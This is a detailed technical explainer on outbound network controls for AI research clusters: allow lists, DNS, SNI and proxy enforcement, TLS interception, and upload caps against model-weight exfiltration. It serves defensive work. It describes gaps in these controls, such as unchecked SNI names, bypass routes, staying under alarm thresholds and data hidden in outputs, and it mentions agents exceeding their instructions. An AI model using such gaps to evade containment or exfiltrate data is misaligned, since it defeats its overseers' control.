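# Domain allow lists and TLS interception as outbound controls for AI research clusters

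## What leaves a research cluster and how a connection is made

Outbound network controls restrict which outside connections an organisation's computers may open and what those connections may carry. On AI research clusters, two such controls supplement egress limiting, which caps how much data can leave in a given time. A domain allow list names the hosts that jobs on the cluster may contact, such as pypi.org, and a gateway refuses connections to any other host. With TLS interception, a machine at the network boundary decrypts a permitted connection, checks the contents, and encrypts them again before sending them on. How well either control works depends on what a cluster has good reason to send out and which parts of a connection are readable along the way.

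### The parts of a cluster

A research cluster is a group of computers that many people share and that can work together on one large job. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such a system into four zones. Researchers enter through the access zone, which has login nodes where they type commands and submit jobs, and machines for moving data in and out. Jobs run in the compute zone, which has from a few to tens of thousands of compute nodes, often with the graphics processors that AI training needs. The storage zone keeps datasets and results on file systems that hold petabytes and sometimes exabytes. The management zone holds shared services such as the scheduler that assigns jobs to nodes, authentication, logs, and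 the DNS resolver, which turns a host name into a network address. The guide covers supercomputing in general, but NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) describes the same systems as basic infrastructure for large-scale AI training.

Any job, service or agent running on the cluster is a workload, as distinct from the person who started it.

In the NIST scheme, only the access zone has a direct link to outside networks. Working clusters vary in how much they let compute nodes reach. On Alps, a Swiss system, login nodes reach the internet directly while compute nodes go through a proxy server, according to CSCS's *Internet Access on Alps*. Sigma2's *Networking on nodes* describes a similar rule for Norwegian clusters, where compute nodes can reach only web services, and only through a proxy. The University of Edinburgh generally allows outbound connections from its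 cluster. Guo and colleagues note that sites often route data transfer nodes around the usual firewall because it would slow transfers. An administrator who restricts the compute nodes therefore still has to decide separately what the transfer and login nodes may reach.

### What goes out in the ordinary course

Most of the traffic that research workloads start is routine, such as downloads of software packages. Installing one package can trigger many more downloads. Guo and colleagues mention a data-mining package, rminer, with 150 dependencies. A list of outbound hosts from Posit, a data-science software company, includes two for Python packages, GitHub and GitLab for code, and others for editor extensions.

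Models and datasets come largely from hosting services such as Hugging Face, which use many host names. Cloudera's *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations* has eleven entries for Hugging Face. One is a wildcard for an entire content delivery network, a service that distributes files for many unrelated customers. The list's entries for NVIDIA's model catalogue include a telemetry host, which receives usage data and serves no files.

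Many researchers also send metrics from their training runs to Weights & Biases, a commercial tracking service. Alliance Doc's *Weights & Biases (wandb)*, which covers a group of Canadian clusters, explains that full use requires internet access and Google Cloud Storage, and that some clusters offer it only to certain groups, through a proxy. Commercial software may contact a licence server. System logs may go to an outside monitoring service and login checks to a cloud identity provider. Calls to model APIs send prompts, which can contain code or data, to a model that runs elsewhere.

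When a workload downloads a package, the file travels inwards, but the workload opens the connection, and every connection carries data both ways. Permission to fetch something from a host is therefore also permission to send that host data, if only the request, so outbound controls have to govern downloads as well as uploads.

### What the controls protect

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the largest of a laboratory's secrets. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, expected them to grow, and argued that their size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Kimi K3, an open model that the company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), or about four and a half bits per parameter. At sixteen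 bits each, the same parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes, so the size of the weights depends partly on how many bits are used to store each parameter. Their value varies less, because whoever holds them avoids the cost of training and, according to RAND, needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture.

Source code and research methods are far smaller than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, describes methods that fit in a few sentences and training systems that take tens of thousands of lines of code. At forty characters a line, fifty thousand lines come to two megabytes, less than one photo from many phones. The paper found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to exfiltrate, and concluded that such ideas lack the natural "size defense" that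 weights have.

Credentials (passwords, access tokens, private keys) are smaller again, at most a few kilobytes each, so sending one out would not trigger any plausible volume cap. Their loss matters mainly because of the further access they give.

Personal and licensed data vary widely in size. Guo and colleagues list patient health information among the data a cluster may store, and leaking even one patient's record is a breach. At the other end, RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes.

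The controls also protect people outside the cluster. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and often writes and runs its own code. It can send requests to a stranger's server, and a harmful request may be only a few hundred bytes long and do damage without leaking any secrets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites an incident that summer involving Hugging Face among its reasons for isolating risky research workloads from the internet.

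### Four sources of risk

An outside intruder is not authorized to use the cluster and gets in through, for example, a stolen password or a flaw in an exposed service. RAND groups attackers into five levels of capability, including high-priority operations by states, which commercial security planning often leaves out.

Insiders already have accounts, and while some mean harm, many more are careless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty specialists, who rated risks from people and weak internal processes as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability to exploit. Much of this risk doesn't involve a network, so a proxy can't catch it. For example, a researcher can leak a method by saying too much at a conference.

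Compromised software is code that a researcher installed in good faith but that also does something the researcher did not intend. It runs with that researcher's permissions. Clusters depend heavily on open-source software and on code that users download themselves, as Guo and colleagues point out, and this exposes them to compromised software.

An agent with valid credentials can also exceed its instructions partway through an assigned task, even when no thief or tampered package is involved.

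Outbound connections can look the same at the network boundary whatever the motive behind them, because each is a workload connecting to an outside address. Controls at that point act on the connection without considering motive. They can therefore block an agent's connection without anyone having to determine what the agent was "trying" to do. Insider leaks are harder to detect this way, because a deliberate leak to a permitted service can resemble normal work.

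### One HTTPS request, step by step

Suppose a job on a compute node needs a package from pypi.org and the network allows a direct connection. The web address begins with https, so the connection will use TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic and proves the server's identity with a certificate.

To connect, the job first sends the domain name to the DNS resolver, which returns the matching IP address, querying servers outside the cluster if necessary. Traditional DNS queries are unencrypted, so anyone on the path can read "pypi.org", though not which package the job will request. Encrypted DNS hides the query from the network between the job and the resolver, but the resolver must still read the name to answer. An organisation that runs its own resolver and blocks the use of others can therefore still see the names.

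Next, the node and the server exchange three short packets to open a TCP connection, an ordered stream that carries all the data that follows. Routers must read packet headers to deliver the packets, so an observer can also read both IP addresses and the port number, normally 443 for HTTPS. The observer can also record the size and timing of packets throughout the connection. The server's address may not identify the website, because many websites can share one address. Clusters can share addresses too. Alps mostly uses private addresses, and CSCS warns users that its public ones are a shared resource which outside services may slow down or block after abuse.

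The node then sends the TLS greeting, called the ClientHello. It lists the protocol versions and ciphers the node supports, normally carries one half of a key exchange, and gives the host name in a field called SNI (Server Name Indication). A server that hosts hundreds of sites needs this name to choose which certificate to return. SNI is normally unencrypted, so a firewall can read it and filter by host name without decrypting anything.

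SNI may become a less dependable source of the destination's name. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard published in March, describes a way to hide the name. The client encrypts its real greeting under a public key that the hosting provider publishes, and wraps it in an outer greeting with innocuous values. An observer then learns which provider the client is contacting but not which of the provider's sites. Rescorla and colleagues acknowledge that unencrypted DNS queries and the server's IP address may still reveal the destination. An organisation that relies on SNI can instead get the name from its own resolver or its own forward proxy, which makes outside connections on behalf of workloads.

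The server replies with its half of the key exchange. In the textbook version, the client picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ, the server picks *b* and sends gᵇ, and each side combines its own secret with what it received to compute gᵃᵇ (all modulo a large prime). An observer who has copied both messages has no practical way to compute gᵃᵇ. The two ends derive their encryption keys from it, so almost everything sent after that point is unreadable to anyone in between. An organisation that wants to read the contents therefore has to hold one end of an encrypted connection.

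In TLS 1.3, the current version, the server sends its certificate under this new encryption, so the network can't read it. The previous version sent it in the clear. The client checks that the certificate covers pypi.org and is in date, that the server holds the matching private key, and that the signatures lead back to an authority in its trust store, the set of certificate authorities it accepts. A properly written program drops the connection if any check fails. To intercept TLS, an organisation adds its own private certificate authority to the trust stores on its machines, so that they accept a proxy answering in pypi.org's place.

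The job sends its request only at this point, with the path of the file it wants and perhaps an access token. An observer can count and time the bytes in each direction but can't see the path, the token or the file itself. The observer also can't tell one GitHub repository from another, since they share a host name, and can distinguish an upload of metrics from an upload of source code only by its size and timing. Where that distinction matters, the organisation can decrypt the traffic at a proxy. It can also serve the material from an internal mirror, a copy inside the cluster, which removes the need for the outside connection.

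### The same request through a proxy

A forward proxy changes the order. The job connects to the proxy and sends a short request to open a connection to pypi.org on port 443. The proxy checks the name against its rules, looks up the address itself, connects, and then relays bytes in both directions. The TLS exchange still runs between the job and the real server, so an ordinary proxy has access to the host name, the port and the volume of traffic, much as a network observer would. However, it gets the name from the job's explicit request and doesn't need to extract it from the TLS greeting.

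CSCS uses environment variables to point its compute nodes to the proxy. Many programs check these variables before they connect, but the variables do not restrict traffic by themselves. A proxy becomes a control when the network blocks every other route to the outside, so that a program that ignores the variables cannot connect.

### OpenAI's arrangement in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) is an early public account of these ideas at a frontier laboratory. The account is now historical, since the company began to rework the isolation of its research workloads in 2026, but it is still a useful example because it outlines a whole system.

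OpenAI ran its research on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used Kubernetes to schedule and manage workloads. It named unreleased model weights as the most important thing to protect. For outbound traffic it used default deny, which means the network refuses any connection that isn't explicitly permitted, and it allowed traffic only to "specific predefined Internet targets". Where a cloud service offered a private link, OpenAI used that instead of a route over the internet, so it had fewer outside destinations to permit. The storage that held the weights also used private links.

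OpenAI's allow list was one of several layers of control. Access to weights in storage required approval from more than one person, permissions for sensitive resources expired unless somebody renewed them, and some higher-risk tasks ran in gVisor, which adds a barrier between a program and its host machine. OpenAI also had monitoring, but deliberately withheld the details. It didn't publish the list of destinations or any measure of how often the controls stopped something, so its account describes the design but provides little evidence of how well it worked. OpenAI acknowledged that research needs change quickly and that exceptions, with other controls to compensate, were sometimes "vital".

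## Limiting the volume of outbound data

The device that enforces an egress limit only has to count bytes, regardless of their content or destination. Allow lists and TLS interception make finer distinctions but need more software. If that software fails, the egress limit still caps how much data can be lost. This cap is useful only for protecting large files, especially model weights.

### Where to enforce a cap

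On a compute node, the operating system or the network card can hold packets back once the node has used its share. This stops one job from taking the whole cluster's allowance. However, software on the node sets the limit, so an intruder with full control of the node may be able to raise it. Network cards also run their own code, and RAND named them, along with graphics processors, as a particularly large gap in hardware auditing. The cluster needs a limit on total traffic as well, because a thousand nodes limited to 1 Mbit/s each can together send 1 TB in a little over two hours.

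Operators usually apply that limit at the gateway, where traffic from all the nodes leaves the cluster. Many gateways use a token bucket. The gateway adds tokens at a steady rate *r*, up to a maximum *B*, and removes one for each byte it forwards. When the tokens run out, it delays or drops packets. At most *B* + *rT* bytes can therefore leave in any period *T*. A compromised node can't change these settings, but the gateway's administrators can, and the gateway may have bugs of its own.

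A cable or port that can't carry data faster than the allowed rate enforces the limit by itself, even if an attacker controls every computer behind it. The organisation then only has to show that no faster route out exists, not that its operating systems, card firmware and gateway are free of flaws. Showing this still takes work, because any data transfer nodes that bypass the firewall need a limit too.

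A fixed link has to be fast enough for the busiest hour, so it can let out far more data in a day than the cluster needs to send. If a cluster sends 20 GB a day, all within one hour, the link must carry about 44 Mbit/s, and at that speed it could carry 480 GB in a day. A gateway with a daily quota of 20 GB would be far stricter. A slower link would be too, if researchers let their uploads queue, since 20 GB spread over 24 hours needs less than 2 Mbit/s.

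Outbound caps also slow downloads, because the receiving computer has to acknowledge the data it receives. Acknowledgements are commonly around 2 percent of a download's volume, so a 10 Mbit/s cap would limit downloads to roughly 500 Mbit/s even with no other traffic. An internal mirror reduces the problem, since the cluster then downloads each package only once.

### How long it takes to remove a file

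The time a thief needs is

*t* = *S* / *r*

where *S* is the compressed size of the file and *r* is the rate the thief can use without anyone noticing. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. At 10 Mbit/s, or 10 million bits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds to leave, about 9.3 days. A 5 KB credential is 40,000 bits and takes about 4 milliseconds.

The table adds a much stricter cap of 12.7 kbit/s, which would let out 5 percent of a terabyte in a year.

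| File | At 10 Mbit/s | At 12.7 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Credential, 5 KB | 4 milliseconds | 3 seconds |
| Source code, 2 MB | 1.6 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Model weights, 1 TB | 9.3 days | 20 years |

To keep the credential from leaving the cluster for a day, the cap would have to be below half a bit per second, which would make the cluster unusable. A volume cap therefore protects large files but not small secrets.

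*S* should be the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the file on disk. RAND advises organisations to assume four bits per weight, whatever precision they use, because four-bit versions of models still perform decently. Stored at sixteen bits each, Kimi K3's parameters would take 52 days to transfer out at 10 Mbit/s. At four bits, they fill 1.4 TB and would take 13 days. Part of a model may also be useful on its own, so RAND suggests treating the effective size as a tenth of the size in memory, or less. A tenth of the sixteen-bit size would take about five days.

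Five days is enough only if the organisation would notice the theft and respond within that time. That is ample if an alarm goes off within the hour and somebody acts on it, but if nobody looks at the traffic until the end of the month, the cap only delays the theft. Without any detection, the cap must be low enough that the model would be out of date before the copy was complete.

### Greenblatt's argument for upload limits

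In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued for capping the outbound data of inference servers, which run a finished model for its users. Most of the data these servers need to send out is text the model generates. If all the text a model generates in its lifetime takes up less space than its weights, or only a few times more, a cap can leave room for the text and still make the weights very slow to copy.

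Greenblatt expected this to hold for a developer's best model, for economic reasons. A company that planned to run a model on vastly more tokens than it was trained on would do better to spend more on training and get a better model. He therefore guessed that a top model would process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a standard result on how to divide a training budget, a model is trained on about twenty tokens per parameter, so the number of tokens it processes in use would be within a few orders of magnitude of its parameter count. Many of those tokens are prompts, which are inbound and don't count against the cap. The argument is weaker for cheaper models that companies run at very high volume.

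Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If each token compressed to a tenth of a bit, the whole output would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. This result depends heavily on the compression, since at one bit per token the output would be as large as the weights.

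He estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to use physical methods, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He said that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the essay.

His estimate depends on model size. Greenblatt later commented that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, had made AI models smaller. Smaller weights take less time to send out under any given cap. But some recent models are still large (Kimi K3 is 1.56 TB), and the intermediate steps can often stay inside the data centre.

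### Compressing the legitimate output

The compression scheme uses two models. The strong model, whose weights need protection, runs in an inner data centre. A weaker model, whose loss the company could tolerate, runs in both the inner data centre and an outer one. The inner centre encodes the strong model's answer, using fewer bits for tokens to which the weaker model assigns a higher probability. A token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 99 percent takes about a seventieth of a bit. The outer centre runs the same weaker model to recover the full text and sends it to the user.

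Fabien Roger tested the idea for Greenblatt's essay with pairs of small open models. He trained the larger model in each pair on a set of instructions and answers, trained the smaller one to imitate it, and measured how well the smaller one predicted new answers. By that measure, the answers needed less than one bit per token, against roughly 36 bits for plain text. Larger pairs needed even fewer bits, though he and Greenblatt doubted the figure would drop below a tenth of a bit without other measures, such as training the larger model to write more predictably. The test made prediction easier than it would usually be with commercial services, because the larger model always chose its most likely next token, while those services usually add some randomness.

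Two years after the essay, Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger, Carlini and Warr returned to Greenblatt's idea in work on text compression. Compressing legitimate output lets an organisation set a lower cap on outbound data without interrupting the service.

### When a day's output is as large as the weights

A busy service may send out as much data in a day or two as its model's weights contain. Greenblatt cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six characters a word, including the space, that is about 600 GB a day. A cap high enough to allow that traffic would also let a terabyte of weights out in 40 hours.

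But a thief would need the whole allowance to finish in 40 hours, and someone would notice because customers would get no answers during that time. A thief who could use only a tenth of the allowance would need 17 days. If the company compressed its text to one bit per token and lowered the cap to match, the same volume of answers would need about 17 GB a day, and a thief using a tenth of that would need about 600 days.

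I find no way around one condition: someone has to be watching.

The reply is only as strong as the monitoring. Every cap sits somewhat above ordinary traffic to allow for busy periods, so a thief who used only that spare capacity would displace nobody's requests. The remedy is to set alarms close to normal use and keep the margin small. Greenblatt also considered data hidden inside genuine answers. He expected this channel to carry little, since users notice odd or poor text, and suggested testing outputs for hidden data. A company can also regularly reorder the model's internal units without changing its behaviour, so that pieces of the model copied at different times no longer fit together.

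Outbound data is easier to limit on a research cluster that doesn't serve the public, because the cluster has no customer text to send. Its researchers may still pull out large logs and results for analysis. Greenblatt suggests putting the researchers' servers next to the data centre, with a separate limit on their outbound data, so that most of the logs and results never have to leave the site.

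### Published provisions on bandwidth

RAND gives the most specific figures. At the third of its five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, an output cap is one of three ways to let staff work with weights. Approved researchers may run any code on a server that holds the weights, as long as the server's total output stays below, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size per year. RAND's sample limit of 400 KB an hour comes to 3.5 GB a year, well under 1 percent of a terabyte.

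RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB for each researcher, with perhaps fifty accounts. If all fifty accounts used their full quotas, they would send out 600 GB a year, more than half of a 1 TB model, so an organisation that uses personal quotas also needs a cap on the total.

At the fourth level, meant to stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups, RAND calls for hardware to enforce the limit, such as cables with limited bandwidth. All continuous connections out of the protected system may together carry about 5 percent of the weights' size per year. RAND adds that setting this threshold accurately needs more research.

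The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because systems differ in how much data they send out. For a 1 TB model, an annual limit of 5 percent of the model's size is 50 GB. A service producing 600 GB of text a day would use that up in two hours, while a research system that sends out only graphs and short summaries could stay within the limit all year.

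In May 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced limits on traffic out of the environments that hold its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these limits "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new controls. Anthropic gave no figures, but expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, so the approach relies on detection as well as on the cap. Setting the limits improved monitoring early on, because staff had to work out what data was leaving and why. The safeguards did not aim to stop nation-states or sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic saw the limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection, should those become necessary. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind these safeguards, so the 2025 account describes the controls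 as they were at launch.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories and security specialists, aims at RAND's fifth and highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls. One of these, SC-7(10), requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to test whether their measures work. The draft adds a physical bandwidth limit around each "Weight Enclave", the isolated part of the network where systems have direct access to the model weights. The limit must hold even if nobody detects the exfiltration attempt. The wider network around the enclave has no external connections either, so the limit restricts how much data can reach other internal systems.

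Thiergart and colleagues state that the limit assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where it isn't, the organisation needs other controls. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, and moving systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. That could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large updates constantly. The draft leaves the bandwidth thresholds as an open question, and the online edition updated on 4 June 2026 was still version 0.1.

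### Where the data goes and what it is

A cap on outbound volume cannot distinguish harmful transfers from harmless ones. A job that sends 5 KB of training metrics to a tracking service uses the same tiny part of the allowance as one that sends a 5 KB private key to a stranger's server. A cap can also block a harmless upload, such as a 50 GB public dataset for a collaborator, while allowing a harmful request of a few hundred bytes. Lowering the cap blocks more harmless uploads but barely affects small harmful requests. To tell these cases apart, an organisation has to check the data's destination, which a domain allow list can do, and its content, which a proxy can do only after decrypting it.

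## How a domain allow list admits or refuses a connection

Enforcing a domain allow list is harder than writing one, because the list contains host names and packets are routed by IP address. The host name appears in only a few places: the DNS query, the SNI field at the start of a TLS connection, and the request a workload sends to a forward proxy.

### Default deny and the enforcement point

An allow list starts from default deny, but many platforms allow outbound connections by default. E2B, which runs sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), gives each one outbound internet access unless the customer restricts it. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, lets a deployment contact any host on the two standard web ports until the customer sets restrictions. By contrast, *Sandbox Network Isolation*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes sandboxes for agents'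 code that by default can reach only the cluster's DNS resolver and the other containers in the same task.

The difference matters most for hosts that nobody thought about. Under default deny, a job that needs such a host fails, and somebody asks for an exception. If the organisation blocks only known bad hosts, the host stays reachable and no failed job alerts anyone to it.

In Kubernetes, administrators use network policies to restrict a workload's connections. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that these policies work on addresses and ports, and that they have no effect unless the cluster has a network plugin that enforces them. Once any outbound rule applies to a workload, Cilium, a widely used open-source plugin, blocks any outbound traffic from it that no rule allows. With any plugin, an administrator can test a policy by trying to connect to a host that it should block.

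The list also needs an enforcement point that the workload can't bypass or reconfigure. If there is a second route to the internet, programs that aren't configured to use the enforcement point will take that route. If the rules are stored inside the workload's environment, an agent with administrator rights there may be able to change them. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall on the host machine, outside the small virtual machine where the code runs. Docker also filters traffic on the host, using an HTTP/HTTPS proxy that, according to its *Policies*, is the only way for traffic to leave a sandbox.

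Some products place the filter closer to the workload. OpenSandbox uses a "sidecar", a second container that shares the workload's network settings. This is easy to deploy, but it relies on the operator denying the workload's own container permission to change those settings.

### A resolver that answers only for listed names

Most connections to a named host begin with a DNS lookup, so the resolver is the earliest place to apply a list. When a workload requests the address of pypi.org, for example, the resolver, or a DNS proxy in front of it, compares that name with the list. If the name matches, it returns the address. Otherwise, it returns an error. In Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies*, that error is the standard DNS code REFUSED. The program then usually reports that it could not find the host.

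The resolver allows or refuses a query based only on the name in it, before any connection exists. It therefore can't stop a program that already has an IP address, for instance from a configuration file. Stopping such a program requires a filter that refuses addresses as well. OpenSandbox's documentation lists its DNS proxy as working and its address filter as planned, so operators who rely on the proxy alone should supply that filter themselves.

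A resolver can also block a permitted name by mistake. Kubernetes workloads often try a name with the cluster's own suffixes before trying it alone. A lookup for cilium.io may begin as cilium.io.namespace.svc.cluster.local, which is not on the list, so the resolver answers REFUSED. On some common container images, such as those built on Alpine Linux, that answer ends the search before the program tries the permitted name. Cilium's fixes are to answer "no such name" instead, or to configure the workload not to add unnecessary suffixes.

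### An address filter fed by name lookups

A packet filter compares each packet's destination address with a set of permitted addresses. Keeping that set correct by hand works badly for large web services.

In April 2026, Rig Research, a small software team, tried to let its agents reach Anthropic's API under default deny. According to Rig Research's *Pitfall*, the team entered the address range Anthropic publishes into a Kubernetes policy. The range was genuine, but connections to the API go first to Cloudflare, a content delivery network with its own addresses. The policy looked valid but blocked every call, and the team withdrew it the same day. Using Cloudflare's addresses instead would not have been a lasting fix, because they change and millions of other customers share them.

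Cilium avoids the manual work by learning addresses from lookups:

1. The workload sends a DNS query, and Cilium's DNS proxy intercepts it.
2. The proxy passes the query to the resolver and records the addresses in the answer.
3. If the name matches a rule, Cilium adds those addresses to the permitted set, taking account of the record's time to live (the period for which a DNS answer stays valid).
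4. The workload connects, and the filter checks the address and, if the rule specifies one, the port.

Cilium controls name lookups and connections separately, so a policy can let a workload resolve any name and still restrict where it connects. In Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a workload allowed to contact api.github.com also tries support.github.com. The second attempt gets no error message and times out at the test's five-second limit, which a researcher could easily mistake for a slow server.

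A filter that learns addresses from DNS answers can handle most address changes. A program that keeps using an old address after the filter has dropped it can still lose access to a permitted site until it looks the name up again. The resolver must also be trustworthy, because its answers determine which addresses the filter opens. Cilium therefore strongly recommends intercepting only queries to the cluster's own DNS service.

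Shared addresses are a more serious source of error. Baseten lets customers list domain names but says that it resolves each name, permits the resulting addresses, and does not inspect the host name on the request. It gives the example of Amazon S3, a storage service that keeps customers' files in "buckets" and serves many buckets from the same pool of addresses. A rule for one bucket's host name also permits traffic to other buckets at those addresses. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* likewise warns that rules based on names have all the limitations of rules based on addresses. Where this matters, the organisation needs a second check that reads the host name in the connection.

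### A gateway that reads the SNI

A gateway can read the requested host name from the SNI without decrypting the connection. It compares the name with the allow list and either forwards the bytes or closes the connection. In an example from Cilium's *Layer 4 Policies*, the refused program reports "Connection reset by peer", which is a faster and clearer failure than a timeout.

After its address rule failed, Rig Research built such a gateway with Envoy, an open-source proxy. Its *Envoy SNI egress gateway* (2026) gives a configuration of about fifty lines with eight permitted host names. The team tested three of them, and each returned its usual response. Connections to google.com and example.com, which were not on the list, were reset. Since TLS still ran between the client and the real server, the gateway never held the team's API credentials. The method worked for a service that the address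 rule had failed to handle, though this was a short test by one team.

A gateway of this kind must also choose where to send the connection. Envoy uses the SNI as the target and looks up the address itself, so it connects to the same name it checked. Envoy's *SNI dynamic forward proxy*, from an older release, labelled the feature alpha and not ready for production, so operators should check its status in the release they run.

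Amazon's cloud firewall instead matches the SNI for HTTPS, or the Host header for unencrypted HTTP, and does not check the destination address, according to AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall*. The client supplies the SNI itself, so the firewall would not detect a mismatch between name and address. AWS now offers an additional check on whether the destination address came from a lookup of a listed domain. In an allow list that uses both checks, a connection must pass both. Administrators shouldn't use the address check alone, because AWS then permits matching traffic without adding a rule to drop the rest.

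Some connections have no readable SNI. SSH and many database protocols don't begin with a TLS ClientHello, and some TLS clients omit the name. A default-deny gateway should refuse these connections, and an administrator can write a separate rule for any that researchers need. Encrypted Client Hello also hides the real name from the gateway.

A gateway may also miss traffic because of how an administrator has set it up. By default, AWS applies its domain lists only to traffic from the private network that contains the firewall. An organisation that sends several networks through one central firewall has to add the address ranges of the other networks, or the firewall will not check their traffic against the list.

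### A forward proxy that the workload must ask

Barking Iguana's *How to Allowlist Egress by Hostname* explains that a forward proxy takes the host name from the workload's request, normally a CONNECT request for HTTPS. If the list doesn't permit the host, the proxy can return an HTTP error, such as 403, which shows that the refusal was deliberate.

Because the proxy looks up the address itself, it can also check the result. METR's proxy will not connect to a listed name that resolves to a private address. The owner of an outside domain therefore can't direct a sandbox to one of METR's internal systems by changing a DNS record.

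The main drawback is that programs have to send their own connections through the proxy. METR names Java clients and SSH among those that ignore the proxy's environment variables. Node.js, a common runtime for JavaScript, reads them fully only in recent versions. In METR's sandboxes, a program that doesn't use the proxy can't reach any outside host, because the network has no other route out. This failure is safe, but a researcher can lose an afternoon to it. The researcher can often set the proxy in the program's own configuration or use a different tool.

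The proxy must also support the type of request that programs send. Rig Research first pointed its agents to the Envoy gateway with the usual proxy variable. The agents sent CONNECT requests, but the gateway was set up for connections that begin with a TLS handshake, so every connection failed, even to permitted hosts. The team instead set up a dedicated DNS resolver that returned the gateway's address for each domain on the allow list. The resolver and the gateway then each had a copy of the list. If the copies differed, a lookup could succeed and the connection still fail, so the team planned to compare them automatically.

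Cilium can transparently redirect a workload's traffic to a forward proxy. In the example in its documentation, however, the redirected request carries the destination's address but not its name. A proxy that filters by name would need to get the name elsewhere, such as from the SNI.

| Method | What it reads | What it decides on | Where it errs | What a refused program sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
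| Resolver | DNS query | Name looked up | Doesn't control the connection; may refuse names with added suffixes | Failed lookup |
| Address filter | DNS answers, then packet headers | Destination address and port | Old addresses; sites that share an address | Usually a timeout |
| SNI gateway | TLS greeting | Name the client states | Missing or encrypted SNI; name and address may differ | Connection reset |
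| Forward proxy | Request to the proxy | Requested name and port | Programs that ignore proxy settings | HTTP error, often 403 |

For most research clusters, a forward proxy is the best default. The client sends it the domain name, the proxy looks up the address itself, and researchers get an error they can understand if the connection is refused. An SNI gateway suits programs that can't be configured to use a proxy. Either one needs an address filter to block other routes out of the cluster, but that filter can be very simple. It allows workloads to contact only the proxy or gateway and a few internal services. The organisation controls the proxy's internal address, so the filter doesn't depend on the changing addresses of outside sites.

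### Exact names and wildcards

An entry in the list can be an exact name or a pattern that covers many names. A list of exact names is easier to review but often omits a name that is needed. METR points out that a download from Hugging Face needs both us.aws.cdn.hf.co and cas-server.xethub.hf.co, and an entry for hf.co covers neither.

A wildcard saves the administrator from finding every such host, but products interpret wildcards differently. The table compares three patterns.

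| Entry | example.com | a.example.com | b.a.example.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| .example.com (AWS) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| *.example.com (Cilium) | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| **.example.com (Cilium) | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

An administrator who moves a list from one product to another therefore has to check what each pattern means there.

Products also limit how broad a pattern can be. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* for the OpenShell sandbox system permits a wildcard only in the first part of a host name and rejects patterns such as `*.com`. METR's strict setting accepts no partial wildcards, though an operator can allow access to the whole internet with a lone asterisk.

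A wildcard can admit hosts that belong to other people, particularly where a provider gives each customer a subdomain. Baseten advises customers to list the exact host name of each model they call, because *.api.baseten.co would permit calls to any model Baseten hosts. Wildcards make more sense when one organisation controls every name under the domain and changes those names often.

### Rules for one workload or one program

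A single list for the whole cluster has to include every host that any job needs. Separate lists for different jobs can be much shorter. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, demonstrates separate rules with two sandboxes. Cilium applies rules according to each sandbox's label and allows only one of them to contact github.com.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built similar controls into Inspect, its open-source evaluation framework. UK AISI said existing sandboxes were too limited for its tests because some could run Python code safely but gave an agent no access to the internet or to files. With Inspect's Kubernetes plugin, test writers can list the domains and address ranges that each test's sandbox may reach. METR's own system translates these settings into Cilium policies. It also has a strict level, at which the person who launches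 a set of evaluations decides what the sandboxes may reach, regardless of the individual tests' settings.

These rules apply to a whole sandbox. If a METR test gives one container internet access, the others in that sandbox get it too, unless the author has cut them off from the network entirely. METR recommends cutting off containers that hold hidden tests or reference answers.

OpenShell's proxy checks both the program making a connection and the destination, and the two must match the same block of the policy. An example in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* lets two package installers, pip and uv, contact pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. If a different program in the sandbox tried to contact pypi.org, the proxy would refuse the connection unless another block permitted that combination.

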